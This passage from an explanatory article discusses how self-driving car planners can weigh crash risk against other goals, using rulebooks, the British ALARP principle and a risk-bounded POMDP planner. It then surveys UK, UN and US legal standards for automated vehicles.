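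Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) use a more flexible ranking in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. Each rule in a *rulebook* scores how badly a trajectory breaks it, with 0 for full compliance. The designer ranks the rules but can leave some unranked relative to each other. Trajectory A is at least as good as trajectory B if, for every rule A breaks more badly than B, A does better than B on some higher-ranked rule.

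For example, a designer might rank avoiding people first, then avoiding vehicles, staying in the lane and saving time. A car could then cross a lane marking to avoid a cyclist, but not to save time. If a collision is unavoidable, a score based on impact speed still favours braking over driving on, whereas a ban on crash states doesn't distinguish between them. Since the ranking can be partial, a regulator could fix the order of the most important rules and let a manufacturer or local authority decide the rest.

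Rulebooks rank trajectories whose outcomes are known. At the blocked junction, the car has to rank actions whose outcomes are uncertain, so the designer also needs a way to score a 1% chance of breaking the top rule. If the planner uses average scores and strict priorities, tiny differences in crash risk again override all lower-priority rules. To avoid this, the designer has to choose a tolerance, which again means deciding how much crash risk to accept for better performance on the other rules.

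### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law has a principle for deciding how much to give up for safety. A risk should be *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP), which means that whoever creates it must take a precaution unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. This test goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner's death. The Health and Safety Executive applies ALARP to risks between two limits. Risks above the upper limit are unacceptable in all but exceptional circumstances, and risks below the lower limit, a yearly risk of death of about one in a million, normally need no further reduction.

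Eastwood and colleagues built this principle into a POMDP planner. Their tree search treats risk as a separate objective, so it returns policies with different combinations of risk and cost. A selection step starts with the least risky policy and moves to a riskier one only if the saving is large enough to justify the added risk. They suggest, for example, that spending more than £5 million per life saved might be disproportionate.

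The planner also has a hard limit on risk. A separate risk model calculates the probability of a disaster directly, so the planner doesn't need a disaster to occur in its simulations. In the test, a robot crossed a four-by-four grid beside a cliff. It had a 1 in 1 million chance of slipping towards the edge, and the limit on the risk of falling was 1 in 100 million. Without the risk model, 100,000 simulations did not reveal the danger, and the robot took a five-move path along the edge. With the risk model, the robot stayed one square away from the edge and took seven moves.

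At £5 million per life, removing a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth £5. If a fall would kill someone, ALARP would require the longer path provided the two extra moves cost no more than £5.

Within its middle range, ALARP is still a form of averaging. If a designer may refuse a precaution only when its cost is more than ten times its benefit, the effect is the same as making the crash penalty ten times as large. A car for which waiting costs 12.5 cents would then wait whenever the chance of a fatal crash is above 1 in 930 million, instead of 1 in 93 million. This weights safety heavily without breaking the continuity axiom, and it seems a better model for a driving planner than an absolute ban.

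### What the law requires

No jurisdiction discussed here requires zero risk. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closest to defining an acceptable level of risk. The government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel "safely and legally" by itself. Section 1 defines "safely" as meeting "an acceptably safe standard", and "legally" as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction.

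Section 2 requires the UK government to publish safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and their use should make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. The first aim is more demanding than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

A company could try to meet this standard with crash statistics, and a planner that maximises expected payoff could pass if its crash penalty were high enough. But the wording resembles the test for careless driving in the Road Traffic Act 1988, under which a court judges how a person drove. A driver who pulls out of a blind junction without looking isn't careful, even if the side road is empty 999 times in 1,000. If regulators interpret the new standard the same way, they could object to GO at any junction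 where a careful driver would look first.

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must show both that a system poses no unreasonable risk and that it drives at least as well as a competent human. *UN automated driving regulation*, a summary by the law firm Shoosmiths, describes the human benchmark as a "competent and careful human driver".

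One sentence in the draft seems to go further. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes it as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", where ADS stands for automated driving system. Read literally, this bans only collisions that the system causes, much like Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Another sentence requires the system to try to reduce the severity of a collision it cannot avoid.

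The rest of the draft doesn't treat the sentence about causing collisions as a demand for zero probability of a collision. Sidley notes that the draft sets no numerical performance requirements. The draft's central requirement is a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that any remaining risk is below an unreasonable level. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal to clarify the sentence, would require a manufacturer to analyse any collision during its real-world testing. One collision would not be an automatic failure, but if the system helped to cause it, the manufacturer would have to show that it had dealt with the causes before approval.

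The comparison with a human driver is flexible too. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed amendment that calls the comparison a general concept and leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it. They could use crash data from a population of drivers, a model of good driving, or both. According to session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after launch than on pass/fail tests. A formal guarantee could serve as evidence in a safety case, but the manufacturer would have to defend the assumptions behind it.

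The UN adopted these rules in two forms. One, a regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale, is not yet in force. UN News expected it to take about a month for the regulation to take effect, but a formal notice dated 30 July 2026 gives countries six months to object (United Nations, 2026). The regulation, provisionally No. 185, will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

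The other is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. It doesn't change any country's law by itself. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of it, and can give written notice if it decides it cannot. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations.

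The US vehicle safety statute defines motor vehicle safety as protection against "unreasonable risk of accidents" and against unreasonable risk of death or injury if an accident happens. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls. According to Sidley, no federal regulation specifically covered automated driving systems as of March 2026. Federal safety standards must be specific and objective, so a requirement like "shall not cause a collision" would be hard to turn into one.

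For now, NHTSA relies largely on guidance and crash information. On 31 July 2026 it asked for comments on topics for new voluntary guidance, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It has also applied to renew its crash-reporting requirements for three more years, with less paperwork and more focus on safety-critical information. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and aims to replace differing state rules with a federal framework.
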